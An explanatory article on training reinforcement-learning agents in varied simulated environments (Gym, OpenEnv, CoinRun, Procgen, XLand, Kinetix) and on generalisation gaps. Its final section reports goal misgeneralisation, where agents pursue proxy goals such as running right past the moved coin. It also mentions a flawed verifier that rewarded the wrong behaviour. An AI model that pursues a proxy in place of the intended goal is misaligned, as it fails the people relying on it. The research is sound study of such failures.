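# Training AI in varied simulated environments: whether it reduces errors and carries over to the real world

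## Simulation environments and the claim that variety reduces errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Much of this practice happens in simulation, where a robot can fall over repeatedly without breaking. A programmer can also easily change the friction of a floor, the layout of a maze or the wording of a request for every attempt. Researchers hope that a model that has practised under many conditions will make fewer mistakes when conditions change again, including in the real world.

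### Learning to balance a pole

In this field, an environment is a program that shows a model a situation, takes the model's action, and returns the next situation and a reward. The model's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing an action based on what it has observed. An episode is one run, from the start until the model succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

The usual first example is cart-pole. A hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the policy must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the policy observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, it pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1, so the total reward is the number of steps the episode lasts. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees,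 if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

Two commands run the whole thing. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action, moves the simulation forward by one tick, and returns the new observation, the reward and a signal if the episode is over. The first program in Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* pushes left or right at random, and the pole soon falls. A learning algorithm improves on this by altering the policy, usually a neural network, so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable. Formally, it looks for the policy π that maximises

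J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each step of an episode and E is the average over episodes. That average runs over whatever episodes training supplies. Nothing in the formula rewards a policy for coping with a situation that never comes up.

### From Gym to OpenEnv

The `reset` and `step` pattern became standard through Gym, a software toolkit released by the AI company OpenAI in 2016. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) wrote in *OpenAI Gym* that they built it because researchers needed good shared benchmarks for comparing algorithms. Gym put cart-pole, arithmetic exercises, Atari games, the board game Go and simulated robots behind one interface, and a website displayed users' scores. It supplied only the environments, and users designed their own agents. Each environment had a version number so that results stayed comparable. For example, cart-pole stops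 after 200 steps in version 0 and after 500 in version 1.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the maintained successor to Gym, which keeps the same pattern and fixes an ambiguity in how episodes end. Gym had not clearly separated episodes that end because of what happened (the pole fell) from those that ran out of time. This affects learning because no more reward can follow a fall, so the algorithm should value the future at zero. At a time-out, the pole may still be standing, and the algorithm should estimate the reward that would have followed. Gymnasium therefore returns separate signals for termination, such as a fall, and truncation, such as a time-out.

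OpenEnv applies the same pattern to language-model agents, which act over several steps by calling tools or issuing commands. Its own commands are `reset`, `step` and `state`. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* traces it to Meta's PyTorch team. It became a project of the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) in October 2026, contributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation still calls the software experimental and warns that its interface may change. Its rivals include *GEM*, which is also modeled on Gym.

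In such an environment, an action might be a request to create a calendar event, and the observation is whatever the calendar software sends back. Rewards need more thought than in cart-pole. The verifier is the part of the environment that decides whether the task was done, and so sets the reward. In an example from Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), the verifier is a database query that checks whether Alice now has writing rights on Bob's project calendar and should return 1. A poorly designed verifier rewards the wrong behavior. In Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the project's maintainers describe a task of drawing a pelican on a bicycle, where structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes although the model had not learned to draw the bird.

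Gym and its successors provide a common interface and a collection of tasks, but using them does not guarantee variety. Many of the classic tasks hardly change from one episode to the next. In cart-pole, `reset` draws each of the four starting values at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole always begins within three degrees of vertical. The pole's length, its mass and the strength of the push never change, so a policy can score 500 every time without having been trained or tested on any other values of these.

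Brockman and colleagues wrote that measuring whether a policy generalises would mean running users' code on a collection of unseen environments, which they judged too expensive. They instead asked users to publish write-ups and code so that others could judge whether an algorithm had overfitted. Five years later, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research still tested policies in exactly the environment used to train them. These policies did badly in slightly altered versions and often failed when only the random seed changed.

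Variety has to be programmed into a simulated environment. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) does this for cart-pole and five other tasks. In its random version of cart-pole, every `reset` draws a new push force between 5 and 15 (the default is 10), a new pole length between 0.25 and 0.75 (default 0.5) and a new pole mass between 0.05 and 0.5 (default 0.1). Each combination is an instance of the environment. Force, length and mass are the axes of variation, meaning the features that differ between instances. The ranges and their probabilities make up the training distribution.

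### Brittle and domain-specific errors

Training in varied environments is supposed to remove two kinds of error that current models make. A brittle error occurs when a small change makes a model fail even though the task is essentially the same. A domain-specific error occurs in one kind of task or setting but not in others.

Calendar Gym, which Turing built for OpenEnv, gives an agent more than 25 tools for reading calendars, creating events and changing permissions. In one test, agents had to grant Alice access to Bob's project calendar. They succeeded 89% of the time when the request included the calendar's exact identifier, but 41% of the time when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Some agents took the first match without checking it, and others made up calendars.

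Turing sells training environments, and it names neither the models it tested nor the number of runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Part of the drop also comes from harder tasks rather than brittleness. When the user describes a calendar, the agent must first work out which of Bob's calendars they mean, although the user still wants the same thing done. Of 500 failed tool calls, 51% used the right tool with wrong arguments and 23% used the wrong tool. Some of the wrong arguments reflected a gap in knowledge of one piece of software, such as assigning the role "admin" in a system where it is called "owner".

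Tests that use single questions and no tools give cleaner evidence of brittleness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, six times each. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout without changing the skill tested or the difficulty. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% on a stricter measure, the probability of getting all sixteen answers right when each of the four prompts in a family is tried four times.

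Part of that fall comes from how the score is calculated. If a model gets a prompt right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five out of six gives 5/15, so one wrong answer cuts a prompt's score to a third. A family's score is the product of four such numbers. The errors also cluster on particular prompts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen answers right in about 70% of families. The actual figure was 92.4%, because it tended to get a given prompt right every time or wrong every time. Among the top 12 models, in most families with any failure, the model failed on exactly one prompt and solved the other three on all six tries. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with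 the same variant.

A model makes a brittle error in the strict sense when it fails one wording or layout of a prompt but solves the other three versions. Across all 18 models, however, only about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed. The rest came from models sometimes solving and sometimes failing the identical prompt. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the 86% figure does not estimate reliability in everyday use. Individual human raters solved 90.8% of the original prompts in the final set.

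Errors on the exam were also domain-specific, with visual perception accounting for 73% of wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon passed the sixteen-answer test on 97.5% of mathematical and symbolic families and 69.9% of visual ones. Human raters, by contrast, did best on pictures.

### The claim and the two gaps inside it

The figures from Calendar Gym and the exam show the errors that variety would have to remove. They don't test the effect of variety, because nobody varied how the models trained. The claim is that, for the same task and the same amount of training, a policy trained on more varied simulated instances makes fewer errors in use than one trained on fewer or more uniform instances.

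"More varied" covers two different things here. It can mean more instances from the same distribution, such as a thousand pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of ten. It can also mean a different distribution, with longer poles or a track that has friction. To keep them apart, write T for average performance on the training instances, F for performance on fresh instances from the same distribution, and U for performance in the world of use. Then

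T − U = (T − F) + (F − U)

T − F is the generalisation gap, which Kirk and colleagues define as expected reward on the training set of instances minus expected reward on the test set. Here, the test set comes from the same distribution as the training set. F − U is what the policy loses because the setting where it is used differs from the training distribution. When the policy is trained in simulation and used in reality, this loss is the sim-to-real gap, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a special case of testing on a different distribution. Both gaps assume zero-shot transfer, meaning the policy gets no further training in the new setting.

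Suppose a policy succeeds on 95% of its training instances, 80% of fresh instances and 50% of real attempts. It loses 15 points between training and fresh instances, and another 30 between fresh instances and real attempts. More training instances can remove the 15-point loss. With a handful of instances, a policy can do well by memorising what works in each, but with a great many it does better to learn a rule that holds across all of them. The 30-point loss, F − U, is harder to remove because more instances from the same distribution never include conditions that the distribution leaves out. The more general rule sometimes works in those conditions too, but adding instances does not guarantee it. Reducing F − U requires a different training distribution or a policy that adapts better to the conditions it meets.

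If every training request in Calendar Gym used the calendar's identifier, ten thousand more such requests would bring F up towards T, but an agent might learn nothing from them about descriptions. Adding requests that describe the calendar instead would change the distribution and, with it, the coverage, meaning whether training includes conditions like those met in use.

Packer and colleagues' experiment shows both gaps in simulation. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, on the default tasks, on random versions, and on extreme versions whose settings lay outside the random ranges. Agents trained on the fixed default usually did much worse on the random version and worse still on the extreme one. Agents trained on the random version did fairly well on new random instances, with PPO succeeding in 71% of episodes, averaged over the six tasks. Because every `reset`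 drew new settings, those agents rarely met the same instance twice, so T and F should be nearly equal. On settings outside the training range, PPO succeeded in 48% of episodes. That figure combines three pairings of training and test versions, two of them with agents that had seen only the default task, so it is a rough guide to F − U. The loss depended heavily on the task. A2C's success rate fell from 100% to 94% on cart-pole, while PPO's fell from 40% to 10% on Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot.

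They also tried methods meant to make policies sturdier or more adaptable, with mixed results. EPOpt, which concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest reward, raised PPO's score on unfamiliar settings from 48% to 59%, but combined with A2C it mostly failed to learn. RL², which gives the policy a memory so that it can adjust to each instance, did worse than plain A2C. The later paper *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports more success on cart-pole with a policy whose network can pass on only limited information about each observation. This policy achieved the optimal score in all six combinations of extreme push force and pole length, but setting the limit too tight sharply reduced the number of unseen settings it could handle.

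The gaps need to be read alongside the scores, because a policy that acts at random has a generalisation gap of about zero but is useless. F − U can also be negative. On MountainCar, where the policy must push a car up a hill, A2C did better on unfamiliar settings than on familiar ones, apparently because the extreme range contained many light cars and strong pushes. A policy with a large F − U may still be very skilled, but at pursuing a proxy goal that matches the intended goal throughout training and differs from it elsewhere.

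Domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings at random during training so that the policy learns to tolerate the variation. It aims to reduce F − U by widening the training distribution, but it can cover only what someone thought to vary. For example, a physical cart-pole has friction that the standard simulated track lacks. T − F is easier to reduce because procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes each instance from a random seed, can produce almost unlimited new game levels. The practical question is how many levels a policy needs.

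## How many game levels an agent must see: CoinRun, Procgen and XLand

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built to measure how many levels an agent must practise on before it can play new ones. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right while avoiding pits, saws and enemies. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin. An episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

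A generator builds each level from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The generator picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² seeds, so an experimenter can fix the number of levels an agent trains on and still test it on levels it hasn't seen.

### CoinRun: equal practice on more levels

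Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained nine agents on the game. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so they differed in the variety of their practice but not in its amount. The team repeated the experiment five times with newly drawn sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes, with no further training on the test levels. These are some of the results for IMPALA, the larger of the two networks they compared:

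| Levels in training set | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| Unbounded | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

The agent trained on 100 levels failed on a third of new levels, while the agent trained on an unbounded supply failed on 1.7%. For the same amount of training, variety removed about 19 of every 20 failures. Training scores did not predict this, since the agent that did worst on new levels scored best on the levels it was trained on.

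The number of levels needed depended heavily on the network. An older network with only three convolutional layers still had a gap of 12 points after training on 4,000 levels, and needed 16,000 to bring the gap under two. Even with an unlimited number of training levels, it solved only 90.0% of new ones, slightly fewer than the 90.9% IMPALA solved after training on 2,000.

The number of levels needed also depended on the game. In RandomMazes, a second test, the agent must find the exit of a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide while seeing only the 9-by-9 patch around itself. After training on 16,000 mazes, IMPALA with an added memory component solved 99.2% of those mazes but 87.5% of new ones. The gap fell below one percentage point only with 64,000 training mazes. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the memory component generalised poorly, so the result may be due as much to that component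 as to the mazes.

### Other ways to close the gap

Regularisation techniques discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The CoinRun team tried several on a fixed set of 500 levels. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers. The team also tried data augmentation, covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours. All four improved results on new levels, though dropout helped less than L2. Combining L2, batch normalisation and augmentation helped only slightly more than the best of them alone, so the team suggested that they correct much the same fault.

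Two ways of adding randomness each raised scores on new levels by more than any of the regularisation methods did, although these agents trained for 512 million steps and the L2 agents for 256 million. One sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and the other gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Randomness varies what the agent experiences without requiring new levels. It plausibly helps because random actions knock the agent off a memorised route, so that it has to practise recovering from positions it would not otherwise reach.

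### Procgen and the fixed sequence of levels

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) tested whether the pattern held more widely. They built Procgen, a set of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. The others include shooters, mazes and a version of Frogger. A generator sets each game's layout, artwork, and where and when objects appear. The team trained a separate agent for every game, for 200 million steps, on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all the games, agents overfitted badly to small sets, and closing the gap between their performance on training levels and new ones took as many as 10,000 levels. Larger networks again learned faster and did better on new levels, while the old three-layer network almost completely failed to train.

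Another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues removed the variety. In every episode, the agent started on the same first level and played through a fixed sequence until it failed. This is roughly how agents had trained on Atari games, the field's standard test for years. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An agent's score in a fixed environment can therefore rise entirely because it memorises moves.

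They also noticed something odd about the training scores. In ordinary supervised learning, a larger training set is harder to fit, so the training score usually falls. In many Procgen games it fell at first and then rose again. The earlier CoinRun paper has numbers for a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, in which the agent must explore a level and collect several coins:

| Levels in training set | Average score in training | Average score on new levels |
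|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

An agent can memorise 100 levels, but 1,600 are too many to memorise well. Beyond that point, what it learns on one level starts to help on others. Both papers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set includes easy levels, where an agent finds rewards by luck and learns skills that it later uses on hard ones. Without easy levels, it may never start learning. When the Procgen team trained agents on one hand-picked hard level in each of eight games, the average reward after 200 million steps was zero.

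The table also shows why the gap is a poor guide to when to stop adding levels. The gap had almost disappeared at 6,400 levels, but adding more still raised the score on new levels by another 40%.

### What a better algorithm could do with 200 levels

A public competition in 2020 compared the effect of better algorithms with that of more levels. The organisers ran the ten best teams' training code on 20 games, including four that the entrants had never had access to (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). Each agent trained for 8 million steps, on 200 levels per game in one track and an unlimited number in the other. Agents in both tracks were tested on 1,000 random levels. Scores ran from roughly 0, for what a policy can earn without seeing the screen, to 1, for near-perfect play.

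The winning team scored 0.61 with 200 levels and 0.77 with unlimited levels. The organisers' baseline, a standard PPO agent, scored 0.20 and 0.37. All ten finalists did better in the unlimited track, but the winner's agents trained on 200 levels still beat the baseline trained on unlimited levels. One team that used ordinary PPO with L2 regularisation and careful tuning came second with 200 levels and seventh with unlimited levels. Teams could enter different code in each track, so the number of levels does not account for all of the differences.

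The organisers trained new agents on each of the four hidden games, so these games tested the teams' training code rather than their agents. The competition did not measure whether an agent trained on one game could play another.

### How the level counts look in 2026

The CoinRun and Procgen level counts are now dated. They come from small networks that learned each game from scratch, and a figure such as 10,000 levels is specific to those networks and algorithms. Later work has mostly confirmed that training on more levels improves performance on new ones, but it has also shown that a reported gap between training and test performance can easily be misleading.

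*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with a player that presses buttons at random. The comparison matters most for Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects coloured keys and opens locks to reach a gem. After 25 million steps on 200 levels, agents solved about 69% of their training levels, where random play solved 35%. On new levels they solved 30% and random play solved 32%, so they had no measurable skill there. The usual report would give only the 39-point gap between the agents' two scores, which suggests that they kept some of their skill. Training for longer, with some other settings changed, had raised the training score without improving play on new levels.

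The way an agent picks its moves at test time can matter as much. A policy assigns a probability to each action, and the tester can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, where a robot digs for diamonds, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. One likely explanation is that an agent that never samples can repeat a useless move forever. A team in the 2020 competition reported that its agent got stuck this way.

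Keshari checked the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. All eleven that tested on new levels chose the agent's actions by random sampling, nine of them without explicitly deciding to, so the published gaps were at least measured consistently. Most of Keshari's own agents trained for only 8 million steps and played poorly. Short training is less likely to explain the Heist result, because the original Procgen agents also finished close to the random score on new levels of that game's easy version.

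An agent that plans may need fewer levels. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a planning agent called Skipper with an ordinary agent that does no planning. Both improved on unfamiliar tasks as the number of training tasks grew, but the ordinary agent matched Skipper only when it trained on a different task in every episode, which is generally possible only in simulation.

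### Levels that people designed

The CoinRun and Procgen tests measure only the generalisation gap, T − F, because their new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues also measured part of F − U by testing agents on human-designed levels.

The researchers used four games modelled on arcade and console titles and wrote a level generator for each, with a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty, while others started at 0 and had the setting rise by 0.01 after every win and fall by 0.01 after every loss. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on a single human-designed level of their Zelda game. These agents scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the four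 other human-designed levels.

The table below gives the results of the best training method in each game, as a share of the maximum score. The generated levels are new and at the highest difficulty.

| Game | New generated levels | Five human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 45–76% |
| Zelda | 66% | 11–47% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 10–20% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% on all five |

In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. Agents trained only at the highest difficulty never learned to win. Agents trained on gradually increasing difficulty won 57% of hard generated levels but none of the human-designed levels. The generator supplied as many levels as training could use, so a shortage of levels cannot explain why these agents failed on the human-designed ones.

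Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels for each game and plotted them on a two-dimensional map with the human-designed levels to see what the generators had left out. The human-designed Solarfox levels fell inside clusters of generated levels. Agents also transferred best in Solarfox, though that result rests on a single training run. All five human-designed Boulderdash levels lay far from any generated level. One human-designed Frogs level had a river on the starting row, which the Frogs generator never produced.

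The map explains only part of the pattern. Agents also lost on the other four Frogs levels, which lay close to some generated ones, and the team could not fully explain why. A plot that reduces a whole level to two numbers can easily hide the feature that matters. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can generalise well across a generator's levels and fail completely on levels that a person would recognise as the same game. CoinRun's generator also leaves a gap by always putting the coin at the far right, so an agent can succeed without learning to look for it.

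### XLand: changing the rules as well as the levels

An agent trained on Procgen's Miner always plays Miner. DeepMind's XLand, which Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe, also varied the aim of the game and the other players. An XLand task has three parts:

- The world is a three-dimensional landscape of floors and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs.
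- The game gives each player a goal.
- The co-players are other agents, which may help, compete or do nothing.

A goal consists of one or more simple statements about the world, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me", which can be joined with "and" or "or". In the test games, a goal had up to three alternatives of up to three statements each. With about 200 basic statements, this gives more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. Hide and seek is one of the simplest, since one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is true. The agent observes its own goal and a first-person view, but not its reward.

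An agent learns nothing from most tasks drawn at random from such a space, because they are far too easy or far too hard. The training program therefore first tested each candidate task with ten episodes played by the agent and ten by a player acting at random. It kept the task only if the agent did not already score highly, the agent reliably beat the random player, and the random player scored badly. Under one example set of thresholds in the paper, the program would drop any task on which the agent scored above 450 in even one of its ten episodes.

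These thresholds also changed during training. DeepMind trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outdid another on separate validation tasks, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. DeepMind trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

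Task selection was essential. Removing it from a later stage of training cut the agents' score on their weaker games by about 65%. Early in training, agents with neither task selection nor a reward for exploring learned nothing useful, although they had the same enormous space of tasks to draw on.

### How XLand scored unseen tasks, and what still failed

The final test had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven co-players. DeepMind kept all of them out of training. Raw rewards were not comparable, because a perfect player might hold its goal true for 800 steps in one game and 50 in another. For each game, the team therefore divided the agent's reward by a yardstick:

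normalised score = agent's reward against its least favourable co-players ÷ best reward that any mix of known agents achieved under the same condition

They reported low percentiles of this score across games instead of an average, because an average can hide games in which the agent earns nothing. The final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile, meaning it reached at least 82% of the reference score on nine games in ten. Its median was 112%. Scores can exceed 100% because the reference score came from a fixed pool of earlier agents, not from perfect play.

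The agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and judged that people could not have solved them either. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and one was impossible because of a physics bug. This supports their statement that the agent scored on every task that humans can solve, but scoring is a weak standard, since reward on a single step out of 900 is enough.

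The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide and seek, which the agent had never played in training. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900. Its play was often resourceful without being well reasoned. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the opponent always went for the yellow one, and picking up the purple sphere would have beaten it. The agent never deliberately picked up the purple sphere. Instead, it stole the yellow one and kept it away from the opponent. In a puzzle that required three cubes in a certain order, it shuffled them around for about 50 seconds until it found an arrangement that worked.

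These episodes fit the idea that varied training taught the agent general habits, such as experimenting until something works, that carry over to new games. But they are single examples that the team selected. The tests also all took place in XLand, so the physics, controls and kinds of objects were the same as in training.

### After XLand

DeepMind did not release XLand's code, but other researchers have built open versions of the idea. One of them, XLand-MiniGrid, uses a flat grid, and thousands of copies can run at once on one graphics chip. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent is given neither the goal nor the rules and must work out both from what happens when it handles objects. For example, a rule might turn one object into another when the agent picks it up. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes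 a version with 13 types of goal and 10 types of rule. Each type is a template, such as holding a certain object, that the generator fills in with different objects or positions.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) went further in variety, though only in two dimensions, generating tens of millions of physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones, but the puzzles range from driving a car to making a robot walk. Many random puzzles are trivial or impossible, so the training program estimated the agent's success rate p on each puzzle in a large sample and chose those with the highest p(1 − p). This is greatest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds.

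After 5 billion steps, the team tested the agents on 74 hand-designed levels without further training. The agents solved most of the small levels and a number of the medium ones, but progress on the large levels was slow and uneven. The generator could have produced any of the 74 levels during training, but it can produce so many different levels that an agent may never see anything close to a particular complicated machine.

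Varied practice also helped agents learn hard levels later. In one level, a car must first reverse away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never succeeded. An agent trained on random puzzles succeeded about 5% of the time when it first encountered the level, and a little extra training on it made the agent reliable. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was rare, and saw such an effect on only 2 of the 74 levels. More often, the agent trained on random puzzles learned a hard level faster than an agent starting from scratch, although it learned at least one level more slowly.

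Even with millions of tasks available, the training algorithm can limit how much an agent improves. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in the original Kinetix set-up stopped improving before 10 billion steps and then got worse, even though they kept getting new tasks. PPO collects episodes from many copies of the environment at once, updates the policy on that batch, and repeats. If the batch is small and the update large, the policy overfits to random variation in each batch and moves around a good solution without settling on it. In a simpler test with 512 generated robot bodies, stalled agents started improving again as soon as the team limited how much each update could change the policy.

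Running more copies of the environment makes each batch more representative and restrains the updates. Beukman and colleagues ran over a million at once on 128 graphics chips, 512 times as many as in the original work, and performance kept improving up to a trillion steps. The test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the trillion steps raised F, but the team did not report whether the agent also got better at levels designed by people. *RLVE* (2025) found a related limit in language models, which did better on unfamiliar environments after training in more environments, but not simply after more data from the same ones.

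## The moved coin: an agent that learned the wrong goal from varied levels

CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so adding more levels from its generator won't show whether an agent is looking for the coin or just heading right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two by moving the coin.

They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, far more than the few thousand that nearly closed the generalisation gap for Cobbe and colleagues. The coin was against the wall at the right-hand end during training, but could be anywhere the agent could reach during testing. The agents were still good at clearing obstacles and dodging enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was no longer any reward.

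An agent that ignores the coin still collects it fairly often, because the coin tends to lie on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their trained agent collected the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a scripted player that only moved right and sometimes jumped collected it on 55.50%. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and pits, which could easily account for the extra 3.63 points. On one level, it jumped against the end wall indefinitely while the coin was visible behind the agent. Without the scripted player for comparison, the 59% would look like evidence that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

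In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. As another control, they made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. The evidence from the original experiment is a little less clear. Those agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some weak influence on them.

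### Failures of capability and failures of goal

A second DeepMind example shows two ways for a trained agent to fail. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know, and in training a partner bot often demonstrates the right order. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and was repeatedly penalised, even though it could observe its past rewards. In this case, a failure of goal, the agent did far worse than one acting at random because it used its skill to follow the wrong order.

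Langosco and colleagues call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, an agent trained on a reward R still acts capably but gets little of R, because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward, R′, the proxy goal. In CoinRun, R rewards reaching the coin, and R′ would reward moving right.

Without a definition of "acting capably", any odd behaviour could count as pursuit of some goal. The researchers compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first is that the agent was heading for some goal, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path under that explanation, averaged over possible goals. The second is that it was following a fixed rule without a goal, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path under that explanation, averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low and that, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).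 The researchers checked the definition on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 that mostly random wandering was. It is impractical for a game as large as CoinRun, so there researchers have to judge by watching the agent.

Shah and colleagues also require that the model be able to do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. Otherwise, they would count the failure as one of capability.

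Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before an agent can misgeneralise in this way. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier to learn, and the proxy may be easier because, for example, it has simpler visual features or gives reward more often.

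The first condition complicates the claim that variety reduces errors. An agent trained on a handful of levels falls into the first unfamiliar pit. Training on 100,000 levels with varied layouts removes that error, but because the agent can now get past the pits, it goes on to reach the wrong place.

### Corners, colours and keys

It is hard to tell exactly which proxy an agent has learned. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the CoinRun results, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward, gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and the critic had learned different proxies even though they were trained together.

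The team found similar errors in two mazes. In the first, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept heading for that corner after the cheese had moved. In the second, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When it was later given a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training levels were consistent with either colour or shape as the goal, so whether this was an error depends on which the designer intended.

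Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same kind of choice with 108 agents. Each learned to fetch an object of one colour and shape, and most then learned to fetch a second. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of test objects. The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier result. Designers therefore can't rely on a general rule about colours and shapes to predict which proxy an agent will learn.

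Keys and Chests is a maze game in which the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys had never matched the reward perfectly in training, unlike moving right in CoinRun.

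### Varying the coin

In CoinRun, the layouts, obstacles and enemies varied, but the coin was always in the same position relative to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the error, and larger shares reduced it further.

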